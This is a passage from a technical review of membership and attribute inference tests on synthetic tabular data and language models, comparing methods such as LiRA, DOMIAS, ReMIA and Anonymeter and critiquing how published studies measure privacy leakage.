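*ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) trained a generator 1,200 times to attack a single record and needed additional data roughly 20 to 74 times the size of the generator's training set. In *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak, Basak and Jana, 2026), a similar attack took 5 to 21 hours to test ten records on a 20-core processor, depending on the generator and dataset. Likelihood-ratio tests on language models also use reference models, which take far more computation to train than these generators.

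That real adversaries lack such resources matters less to a data holder who wants to know whether a record leaks at all. But the data requirement is a problem for data holders too. To run this test, a hospital with 75,000 records may have to train its generators on only 1,000 of them, and the result may not hold for a generator trained on all 75,000.

Several newer tests are designed to need less computation. DOMIAS compares how common records like the target are in the synthetic data and in other real data, on the assumption that an overfitted generator produces too many rows near its training records. Scassola and colleagues' ReMIA trains the generator only twice, on datasets that contain different people. It then trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, and checks whether the same classifier can identify which training dataset each real person came from.

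### Results on tabular generators

Of these studies, *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports the lowest risk. Fantino, Rondina and colleagues ran four tests that need no reference models on three datasets of 1,000 to 27,000 people, with 30 random splits of each. Mixup, which averages pairs of real records, was easy to attack, with an AUC of up to 0.8. The neural generators TVAE, CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ all stayed below 0.6. The newer tests, including DOMIAS, did no better than measuring the distance to the nearest synthetic row.

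Fantino and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ can produce data for sharing without compromising confidentiality. Their AUCs average over all targets, and the researchers left out reference models because of the computation required. In Yao and colleagues' census experiment, a CTGAN exposed the only "Holland-Netherlands" respondent.

Scassola and colleagues show how much the choice of test and target matters. They trained each generator on 1,000 records of the Adult dataset, which comes from the US census. For the reference-model attack they used two targets, the most unusual record and one of average unusualness. These are the AUCs:

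| Generator | DOMIAS | ReMIA | Reference models, average record | Reference models, most unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| SynthPop | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Aindo | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| ARF | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| CTGAN | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

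For SynthPop, the AUC is 0.60 or 0.79 depending on the test. Over three datasets, the reference-model attack on the most unusual record consistently beat guessing in 19 of 21 cases, compared with 9 of 21 for the average record. Distance to closest record did so in 3 of 33. The scores for the unusual and average records had a rank correlation of zero, so neither could be used to predict the other. ReMIA's scores track those of the attack on the average record fairly well, but they hardly correlate with those of the attack on the unusual record and are 16 points lower on average. This weakens the claim by Scassola and colleagues that ReMIA is about as sensitive as the best attacks. All three researchers work for Aindo, whose own generator is in the table.

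They also found that every generator without a significant measured risk produced poor-quality data, so a low score can simply mean that the generator learned very little.

Pathak and colleagues measure how far known members and non-members are from the nearest synthetic row, fit a smooth curve to each set of distances, and use the two curves to estimate the probability that a new record is a member. They tested six generators on four datasets, and half of the targets were members. Based on their reported F1 scores, 9 of the 24 combinations of generator and dataset exceed 0.2 on the relative scale, all on two hospital datasets. Against CTGAN, which looked safe in Fantino and colleagues' study, the attack was 84% accurate on Texas hospital records and 50% accurate on UK census records, which is no better than guessing.

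The hospital results are surprisingly high for generators trained on hundreds of thousands of records, since one record among so many usually has little influence. Even a generator with differential privacy reached 71% on the Texas data. A systematic difference between the training half and the held-back half would produce results like these without any memorisation, so the results need checking for such a difference before anyone treats them as evidence of leakage.

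It is even harder to accept their claim to have found at least 10% of members at a false-positive rate of one in a million for some synthetic census data on which the test did little better than guessing. The test set had only about 85,000 non-members, so the lowest nonzero rate it could measure was about one in 85,000.

Competitions give a better idea of what determined attackers can do. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 71 participants attacked diffusion models trained on 20,000 Czech bank transactions. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the winning team found 25% of the members using only the synthetic data, and 46% when it also had the model. When the models used several linked tables, the figures were 23% and 35%. This is clear evidence of leakage, but how worrying it is again depends on p. Half of the candidate records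 in the contest were members, so about 71% of the records flagged by the first attack, which found 25% of members, were members. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, the figure would have been about 2.5%.

An experiment by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues supports Desfontaines's point that a failed attack shows very little. They built fake "synthetic" datasets containing copies of real training records and checked whether various tests detected the copies. When they copied in all of the training records, a simple count of exact matches gave the maximum score of 1 on all three datasets, while DOMIAS gave 0.54, 0.32 and 0.03. They suggest that their density estimate was too crude, or that the non-members looked too similar to the members. Implementation probably matters a lot. On one of the same datasets, with 1,000 training records and the original DOMIAS code, Scassola and colleagues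 found that the score rose with the share of copied records almost exactly as it should.

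## Do membership tests work on models trained on web text?

Testers of language models try to determine whether a passage of text, usually no longer than a couple of hundred words, was in the training data, just as testers of synthetic tables do for one person's row. Suppose Ana described her treatment on a patient forum, and a company later trained a language model on billions of web pages. A tester who has her post would try to determine whether those pages included it.

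### Scoring a passage

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and at each position it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The tester runs Ana's post through the model and notes the probability of each token that actually came next. The usual score is the loss, which averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the T tokens of the passage x:

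loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

A three-token passage whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 has a loss of (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.22)/3 = 1.07. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest test classifies a passage as a member if its loss is below a threshold.

But a passage's loss also depends on how easy the passage is to predict. A standard cookie notice has a low loss even if that copy wasn't in the training data, and a post full of odd spellings has a high loss even if it was. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried four ways of allowing for this. The tester can subtract the loss that another language model gives the same passage, divide the loss by the passage's compressed size, compare it with the losses of slightly altered copies, or average the loss over only the least probable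 tokens. Researchers call the other language model a reference model too, but somebody else has usually trained it, so the tester can't control whether its training data included the passage.

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, uses reference models in the full sense. As in the classifier attacks on synthetic data, the tester trains many models on similar data, about half of them with Ana's post and half without it. The tester would then:

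1. Record the loss of each model on the post.
2. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with the post (mean μ_in, variance σ²_in), and another to the losses of those trained without it (μ_out, σ²_out).
3. Measure the target model's loss on the post, s, and compute how much better it fits the "in" curve than the "out" curve:

Λ(x) = N(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s | μ_out, σ²_out).

Suppose the average loss on a post is 2.0 for models trained with it and 2.4 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. If the target model's loss is 2.1, Λ is about 2.7, so this loss is 2.7 times as likely if the post was in the training data as if it wasn't. But one post among billions usually changes a model very little. If the average with the post were 2.39, Λ would be only 1.08, and the loss would be almost no evidence that the post was in the training data.

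Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that this ratio gives the most powerful test possible if the losses follow bell curves. The main obstacle is that LiRA requires training dozens of models, and training even one large language model is expensive.

### Early results

Duan and colleagues ran the loss test and its four variants on Pythia, a set of open language models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile is randomly split into training and test text, so they took members from the training text and non-members from the test text. Against the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, the AUC over the whole Pile ranged from 0.51 to 0.56. The test that subtracts another model's loss did best. GitHub code was the only part of the Pile where any test exceeded 0.6.

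Duan and colleagues found two likely reasons why the attacks do poorly on these models. The first is that most developers train on a web corpus only about once, whereas earlier successes involved models that had trained on the same text ten times or more. Across models trained for different numbers of passes over their data, the AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes. The second is the size of the corpus. When Duan and colleagues tested Pythia at successive points in training, the attacks improved over the first few thousand steps and then got worse as the model trained on more text. They suggest that the model overfits when it has seen little data per parameter, and generalises better as it sees more.

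These results left open whether the models leak very little or the tests were too weak. Meanwhile, other researchers were reporting much higher scores.

### Finding true non-members

Most of those higher scores came from benchmarks that researchers assembled after a model's release. The developers had not set aside any text from the same source, and often had not disclosed the training data. Researchers therefore guessed that old, widely copied text was in the training data and treated it as members, and used text written after the training cutoff as non-members. WikiMIA, the best known of these benchmarks, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members.

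Members and non-members differ in much more than membership, and a tester can tell them apart without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that never query any model. On WikiMIA, one classifier labeled a passage a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. This found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published test that queried a model. A classifier based on which words occurred in the passage found 94.7%.

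They beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks they examined, though sometimes narrowly. These are six of them:

| Benchmark | Source of non-members | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Later Wikipedia pages | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
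| Gutenberg | Re-collected books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints, all earlier months | Preprints from the month after the cutoff | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one earlier month | Preprints from the month after the cutoff | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Translated image captions | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

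The preprint benchmarks show how hard it is to fix the problem afterwards. On the version with all earlier months, Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, which found 10.6% of members with no false positives. A narrower version compared only February 2023 with March 2023, but GPT-4 came out in March, and papers from that month were about 25 times more likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4". LAION-MI matched its two groups on average, but a few rare characters, including Russian letters, still revealed which group some captions came from.

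The published tests may have detected some membership, but a blind classifier's success means that nobody can tell from these benchmarks how much. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently reached the same conclusion using six datasets that more than ten papers had used. Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, also blamed mismatched non-members for the apparent success of membership tests. Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) suspect that the same mismatch explains why results vary so much between settings.

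Benchmarks like WikiMIA are now mainly of historical interest, and their replacements try to restore a random choice of members. Meeus and colleagues list four options:

- **Random splits of open training data.** This is what Duan and colleagues did with the Pile. It only works for models whose developers published their training data.
- **Random sequences added to the training data.** These canaries can't occur anywhere else, so membership is certain. But they resemble a leaked password more than they resemble Ana's post.
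- **Fine-tuning on a random half of a small dataset.** Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new text, and it usually leaks far more than the original training, called pretraining.
- **Statistical controls for differences in date and content.** One example is to compare only texts from just before and just after the cutoff. The February and March preprints show how small a gap can still cause trouble.

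Blind tests are now also used as controls. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes one version for models pretrained on many tables. The tester repeats the whole procedure on a model that trained on none of the datasets under test, keeping the original labels. Any success on this model must come from differences between the datasets, so the tester counts only the additional success on the target model.

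### Near-duplicates

Random splits don't solve the more basic problem that the same text often appears on several web pages. Suppose a news site quotes most of Ana's forum post, and the training data contain the article but not the forum page. For Ana, the post is effectively a member, because the model trained on most of its words. But it is formally a non-member, so if a test flags it, the tester counts a false positive.

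Duan and colleagues measured how much non-member passages in the Pile overlap with the training text. For each passage, they computed the share of seven-word runs that also appeared somewhere in the training text. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 39.3% for preprints and 76.9% for GitHub code. A 200-word passage contains 194 such runs, so a typical Wikipedia passage of that length shares about 63 of them with the training text.

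They also tried the reverse, changing a tiny fraction of the tokens in real members while keeping the wording or meaning close to the original. The tests then classified these passages as non-members, often with more confidence than they classified true non-members. A low score may therefore mean only that the model trained on a slightly different copy.

Duan and colleagues propose that overlap makes members harder to distinguish from non-members, and they found that the tests worked better on non-members with less overlap. But overlap doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because GitHub code had both the highest overlap and the highest AUC of the domains they discuss.

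Removing the duplicates does not fully solve the problem either. Meeus and colleagues warn that deleting overlapping passages after a random split can itself make members and non-members differ. A privacy audit would probably do better to test whether the model trained on any text containing the sensitive passage than whether it trained on one particular file.

### LiRA at scale

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether earlier tests failed because they were weak. The study appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

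Hayes and colleagues avoided the non-member problem by training every model themselves. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web texts from C4, a public corpus. Each text was therefore a member for about half of the models and a non-member for the rest, so members and non-members did not differ in date or topic. They trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models had from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and the largest pool contained 100 million texts, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000.

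They used 128 reference models for each attack, since doubling the number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. For their main experiment, they trained each model in a single pass on 20 tokens per parameter, following a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
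| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beats guessing, so pretrained models leak membership information. However, its AUC never reached 0.7, even with this much computation and reference models trained exactly like the target.

The researchers had expected about the same result at every model size, because the training data grew in proportion to the model. They have no firm explanation for the uneven pattern, but they mention differences between training runs and the choice of scaling rule as possible causes. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models leaked more. The table is therefore a poor basis for predicting leakage in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

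Repetition had a much clearer effect. When the 44-million-parameter model was trained once on its full dataset, the AUC was 0.620. When it was trained twice on half of that dataset, for the same total amount of training, the AUC was 0.744. In another experiment, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. (The 0.573 is lower than the figure in the table because this experiment used a different learning rate, and runs also vary.) This matters for real corpora, because a text that appears on many websites is effectively repeated even if the developer makes only one pass.

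The AUC also does not show how unstable the decisions about individual texts are. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the texts. The AUC hardly changed (0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007), but the decisions about individual texts often did. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for about 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with about half of the copies giving "member" and half "non-member". At a rate of 0.1%, the same was true of about 15% of the correctly identified members.

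Test results for the same text can vary between training runs, perhaps partly because texts are easier to detect if they come late in training, and the order changes with the random seed. Longer texts also tend to be easier to detect. An adversary has only one copy of the model, so a correct guess still reveals whether a text was in its training data. But someone who wants to show that a company trained on Ana's post would need stronger evidence than a single positive result, because the same data in another order might have produced a different result.

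### Membership and extraction

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts LiRA detects are the ones a model can reproduce. They selected the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model in their main setting; 713 of these were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is more sensitive than the usual extraction test, in which the tester generates one continuation and checks whether it matches.

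The highest probability was about 0.0067, so the model would reproduce that passage about once in 150 attempts. For most of the texts, both members and non-members, the probability was below about 10⁻⁴⁴. Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between the two kinds of vulnerability and conclude that the two tests pick up different signals.

If training on a passage lowers its average loss per token from 2.3 to 2.0, a 50-token continuation becomes about 3 million times as probable. With enough reference models, LiRA can detect that shift, because it measures how much training changed the text's probability. Extraction depends on the absolute probability, which is still only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so extracting the passage is practically impossible.

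I would not read too much into the missing correlation, though, because almost nothing was extractable from this model, which leaves very little variation for a correlation to show up in. Hayes and colleagues also looked only at the texts with the highest membership scores. Their results are good evidence that a high membership score doesn't imply that a model will reproduce the text, but little evidence on whether the texts a model does reproduce also get high membership scores. The continuations were also ordinary web text, and the researchers did not single out names, addresses or other identifiers.

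### Cheaper tests on pretrained models

Few people can train 128 reference models, so researchers have kept looking for tests that need less computation. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the text a model writes, so it can be used on commercial models that don't reveal probabilities. The test gives the model the beginning of a passage, asks for many continuations, and measures how much of the real continuation appears in them as matching runs of words. The more closely the best matches resemble the original, the more likely it is that the passage was in the training data.

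On WikiMIA, the test reached an AUC of 0.64 against one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an older test that also uses only text output. But a blind classifier does far better on WikiMIA, so the result is weak evidence of leakage. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that few other benchmarks exist for models whose training data are secret. They also built a harder version in which members and non-members are old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries. This removes most of the difference in topic, but a rewritten summary can still mention recent events, so the harder version also needs a blind baseline.

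They found that newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to attack, and interpret this as a sign that privacy protection is improving. Other explanations are at least as plausible, such as a larger training corpus or later training that makes a model less likely to recite text.

Testers can also save computation by pooling many passages. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on large language models, but only when the tester combines the scores of multiple documents. Weak signals add up here much as they did across the genetic variants in Homer and colleagues' study. If a single passage gives an AUC of 0.55, and the scores are independent and follow bell curves, averaging 100 passages gives about 0.90. Pooling also adds up any differences in date or style between members and non-members, so choosing good non-members matters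 even more. Pooling is more useful to a publisher with thousands of articles than to Ana, who wrote one post.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, instead score each token separately, because most of the words in a sensitive text are not sensitive. For each position, they compare the probability of the actual next token with its average probability under reference models, and add a term for how far the model's predictions as a whole differ from those of the reference models. In one example, a passage had an average score of 0.451, but the personal details in it averaged only 0.243. A tester using the passage's average would have overestimated how well the model remembered those details. In Ana's post, the number 48,316 matters much more than the words around it, and an average over the whole post could also hide a strong signal at that number.

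Their method builds on RMIA, an alternative to LiRA that compares the target passage with many other texts. Hayes and colleagues chose LiRA because it performed better than RMIA in their setting. Tao and Shokri reply that Hayes and colleagues' version of RMIA departed from the original, that the two tests are about equally good with many reference models, and that RMIA is better with few. This dispute affects which test an auditor with few reference models should choose, but it doesn't change the finding that tests on pretrained models gave AUCs below 0.7 in typical conditions.

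### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning leaks much more because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them for several passes. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which is often public. They run a passage through both models and look only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. At each one, they measure how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the total of the increases divided by the total of the decreases, and a high score suggests that the fine-tuned model was trained on the passage.

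With GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this test identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier test. It requires no training and runs each passage only once through each of the two models. The members and non-members were 10,000 passages each from the same dataset, so the result is much easier to trust than one from WikiMIA.

The fine-tuning method made a large difference. On a set of news articles, the test found 82.6% of members when Ilić and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For Llama-2, a larger model from Meta, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. LoRA thus seems to reduce leakage while using little compute, though, as with synthetic data, a low score may only mean that the model learned less from its training data.

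Rossi and colleagues improved LiRA by modelling the loss of every token and the correlations between tokens. The usual version averages the loss over the whole passage, which discards information about which tokens the model predicts unusually well together. They tested the new version on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which they fine-tuned for seven passes on conversations in which people describe themselves, and on an older type of language model that they trained from scratch on the same conversations. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the new version found up to 87.5 times as many members as the usual one. One variant found more than 95% of the canaries they planted, which were made of random tokens. This suggests that a standard LiRA audit can miss many members, but the numbers can't be assumed to hold for web-scale pretraining, where a model typically trains on each text once.

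Hallinan and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models, using the instruction data behind the Tülu family of models. They took members from datasets the developers had selected and non-members from datasets the developers had considered but rejected. The two groups may differ in style and subject, so the non-member problem can recur even when the training data are public.

### From error rates to a verdict

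Suppose a patients' group has 10,000 forum posts and wants to know which ones a company trained on. Its test detects 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which would be a good result for a pretrained model. If half of the posts are members, the test correctly flags 500 and wrongly flags 50, so 91% of the flagged posts were in the training data. If one post in a hundred is a member, it correctly flags 10 and wrongly flags 99, so 9% of the flagged posts were in the training data.

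| Test | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision if half are members | Precision if 1 in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patients' group's test | 10% | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| The same, with 100 times fewer false positives | 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 91% |
| Ilić and colleagues, fully fine-tuned GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 66.3% | 1% | 98.5% | 40% |
| The same, at a stricter threshold | 14.0% | 0.1% | 99.3% | 59% |
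| Ilić and colleagues, GPT-2 with LoRA, news articles | 1.5% | 1% | 60% | 1.5% |

Nearly all benchmarks use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes tests look more conclusive than they would be in many real searches. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of their 1,000 top-scoring texts were members, but half of the texts in the pool were members. If only 1 in 100 had been, about 2% of the texts above the same score would have been members.

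The right proportion depends on the candidates. A developer who scrapes the public web has probably collected most popular Wikipedia articles, but may have collected very few posts from a forum that requires a login. Precision, like the relative F1 score, changes with this proportion, so anyone who wants to act on a flagged post has to estimate the proportion first. If the developer hasn't disclosed its training data, that estimate may be little more than a guess.

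## How can an attribute test tell a leaked fact from a good guess?

An employer who wants to know Ana's viral load may not care whether her record was in the training data. To test for attribute disclosure, a tester gives a simulated adversary Ana's quasi-identifiers, lets him use the synthetic data or the model to predict her viral load, and compares his prediction with the true value. A correct prediction is hard to interpret because the model may have learned general medical patterns that make the value predictable, as a doctor might predict it, without revealing anything specific to Ana's record.

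Pilgram and colleagues found that testers commonly treat high accuracy as a privacy violation in itself. By that standard, synthetic data could pass only if the generator lost the relationships between variables that make the data useful. For example, a dataset that shows which patients tend to develop a disease helps with prevention because its predictions also hold for other people.

### Members, non-members and chance

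The panel's recommendations R6 to R8 address this problem. Under R6, only predictions about members count. If the clinic's model also predicts the viral loads of patients at another clinic, it has learned something about HIV in general, which the panel does not treat as attribute disclosure. Under R7, testers should report how much better the predictions are for members than for non-members. Under R8, they should call a large gap unacceptable only if the predictions about members are also accurate in absolute terms. Agreement was strong, and the middle half of the panel gave identical scores on each of the three statements.

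A tester can obtain the non-member baseline in two ways. The first is to train reference models with and without Ana's record, which isolates its effect but requires new models for every target. The second is to hold some real records back from training and run the same attack on them. Pilgram and colleagues use the second method in their practical guidance and note that it takes much less computation. However, it measures the average effect of being in the training data, which may differ a lot from the effect on Ana.

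In their example of R8, the adversary predicts whether each person has a diagnosis. If the AUC is 0.9 for members and 0.6 for non-members, the adversary learns members' diagnoses with high accuracy, partly because their records were in the training data. If the AUCs are 0.4 and 0.1, the difference is again 0.3, but they do not count this as attribute disclosure because both AUCs are worse than random guessing.

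The second pair of numbers is an odd choice, because an AUC of 0.1 means that the predictor ranks people almost exactly backwards. An adversary who noticed this could reverse the ranking and get AUCs of 0.9 for non-members and 0.6 for members. The rule makes more sense for a fact that is hard to guess. Suppose the adversary correctly predicts the exact viral load of 3% of members and 1% of non-members. The success rate is three times as high for members, but anyone acting on the predictions about members would be wrong 97% of the time.

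But a low average, like a low AUC, can hide severe leakage about a few people. A tester who applies R8 should therefore check the accuracy of the most confident predictions as well as the overall accuracy.

The panel also left open how large a gap is too large. Models usually predict somewhat better for the records they trained on, so some gap will nearly always remain. The organisers included thresholds for attribute disclosure in their early statements but dropped them because the supporting evidence came from general experience with prediction models and had no direct connection to privacy.

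### Anonymeter

Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) provide an open-source tool for this kind of comparison, Anonymeter, which they describe in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*. It scores three risks, and the one that corresponds to attribute disclosure is inference risk. The procedure is:

1. Split the real records at random into a training set and a control set, and train the generator on the training set only.
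2. Pick random targets from the training set, and assume that the adversary knows some of their attributes.
3. For each target, find the synthetic row that is closest on those attributes. The adversary's guess is that row's value for the secret attribute.
4. Count a guess as correct if the category matches exactly, or if a number falls within a chosen tolerance.
5. Repeat the attack on targets from the control set, using the same synthetic data.
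6. Repeat it once more with random guesses, to check that the attack works at all.

If r_train is the success rate on training records and r_control the success rate on control records, the risk is

R = (r_train − r_control) / (1 − r_control).

Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are correct for training records and 80 of 100 for control records. The general usefulness of the data explains 80 of the 90 correct guesses, which leaves 10. A perfect attack would get all 100 right, 20 more than the control, so R is 10/20, or 0.5.

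The division makes R unstable for attributes that are easy to guess. If 95% of control guesses are correct, a difference of only 2.5 guesses in 100 can raise R to 0.5. Giomi and colleagues used 2,000 guesses per attack. With that many, chance alone would give R a standard error of about 0.14 when the control attack succeeds 95% of the time, compared with about 0.06 at 80%. They therefore left out runs in which the control attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, which removed about 7% of the inference results on Texas hospital data and 22% on US census data. This leaves a gap in coverage. If 95% of the clinic's patients have an undetectable viral load, the analysis may omit that attribute, even though a leak would harm the other 5% most.

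When an attack does no better than random guessing, Anonymeter warns the user that the result is meaningless and should be left out, whereas under R8 the panel would take it as a sign that there is no disclosure. Anonymeter's rule is safer, given Desfontaines's point about failed attacks. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If most patients share one value, an adversary who always guesses that value will do much better than one who picks among the possible values at random.

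To check that the score tracks real leakage, Giomi and colleagues built mock synthetic datasets by mixing a known share of copied training records with real records from other people. With no copies, the reported risk was roughly zero. It rose in proportion to the share of copies and matched that share once the adversary knew 10 to 20 attributes. The experiment is less informative about generators that retain a single unusual value, such as "Holland-Netherlands".

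They then tested the neural generator CTGAN with and without differential privacy. With it, inference risk was lower by a factor of about 1.5 on the Adult census data and 2.2 on the 1940 census, although ε was 32 and 28, respectively. This fits R9, which calls for running the tests unless ε is close to 0. The private versions also had lower utility, which probably explains part of the reduction in risk. On the Texas data, differential privacy made little difference to the measured risks.

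Other tools have adopted the method. *FEST* (2025), a later framework for evaluating synthetic tables, uses Anonymeter's attacks for its own inference test.

### Attacks that only impute

A control group of non-members shows whether members' own records contributed to the adversary's success, but not whether he needed the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) studies that question. Imputation is the standard statistical technique for filling in missing survey answers using patterns in the answers people did give. An adversary who has records of similar people can impute Ana's viral load without using the clinic's model.

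They trained neural networks on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and on 50,000 US census records to predict high income. The adversary knew everything in a target's record except one attribute, such as ethnicity. In the basic attack, the adversary sends the model a version of the record with each possible ethnicity and picks the one for which the model gives the highest confidence to the patient's actual procedure. The imputing adversary instead trains a small network on other people's records to predict the missing attribute.

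In three of four settings, three of the four attacks tested did worse than always guessing the most common value. The fourth attack, which combined the model's confidence with imputation, was about as accurate as imputation alone.

Jayaraman and Evans argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure because the people most at risk are usually those with a minority value. They had the adversary list the 100 patients he was most confident were Hispanic, then counted how many were. About 28% of all the patients were Hispanic, so a random list of 100 would contain about 28 Hispanic patients.

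| Similar records the adversary already has | Imputation without the model | Imputation plus the model's outputs | Imputation plus the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An adversary with 5,000 similar records got no clear benefit from the model. An adversary with 50 records did worse with the model than by guessing on his own, but got half of his list right when he could also inspect the model's internals. He found the ten neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with ethnicity in his 50 records, then combined their activity on each target's record with his imputation.

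That gain did not depend on whether the targets were in the training data. In one experiment by Jayaraman and Evans, the attack on the model's internals identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. After they deleted these patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 others had become exposed. Some patients did become safer, but with so many newly exposed, variation between training runs could account for much of the change. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1, a much stronger guarantee than in the CTGAN experiment, did not reduce the attack's success either.

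These results come from small classifiers with a single prediction task. A large generative model can reproduce parts of records, so an attack on one might find more that imputation could not. The design of the comparison carries over all the same. An adversary's success can exceed three different baselines, and each of them supports a different conclusion:

| Success on members exceeds | What the tester can conclude |
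|---|---|
| Naming the most common value | The attack works |
| The same adversary without the model | Access to the model helps him learn about these people |
| The same attack on non-members | Members' own records contributed to what he learns |

Only the last of these is evidence of memorisation, but researchers have often reported attribute leakage on the basis of the first.

### Harm to people outside the data

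An accurate inference can hurt someone whose data the developer never had. Suppose the clinic's model shows that people in Ana's postcode who take a certain combination of medicines almost always have HIV. An employer could use this against an employee who has never been to the clinic. Comparing members with the non-member baseline would not detect this harm, because the prediction is just as accurate for both groups.

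Jayaraman and Evans object that it makes no difference to the person harmed whether the adversary exploited her record or a general pattern. Some researchers dismiss inference from general patterns as ordinary science. Jayaraman and Evans agree that releasing a model adds no risk if the adversary could already find the pattern in public data, but often he cannot, as with the adversary who had only 50 records.

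Pilgram and colleagues accept that releasing data can harm non-members, and that accurate predictions can reveal stigmatising patterns about a group. They treat this as a question of group ethics. They argue that privacy metrics are not meant to measure such harm and cannot do so, and in R6 they leave it to a broader ethical framework. Their idea of disclosure is much narrower than the one Dalenius proposed in 1977, which also counted learning a fact about someone outside the survey.

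The panel's division makes sense for finding memorisation because the two problems have different remedies. If the leak depends on Ana's record, she can protect herself by withholding it, and the developer can delete it or train with differential privacy. If the adversary relies on a general pattern, none of these measures helps. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the developer then has to limit access to the model or find a technical way to limit what it discloses.

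But the reply leaves data holders with little practical guidance. A clinic could report a gap of zero between members and non-members, release its model, and give local employers a good new predictor of HIV status. Comparing how well an adversary predicts HIV status with and without the model would measure this effect, and nothing in R6 prevents a clinic from reporting the result to its ethics committee alongside the attribute test.

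### Two audits of hospital models

The effect of a control group is easiest to see in models that continue a patient's medical history. Developers train these models on long sequences of codes for diagnoses, medicines, procedures and test results, much as they train language models on text. Given the start of a record, such a model generates what might come next. Its output can look the same whether it is making a good clinical prediction or leaking the patient's record.

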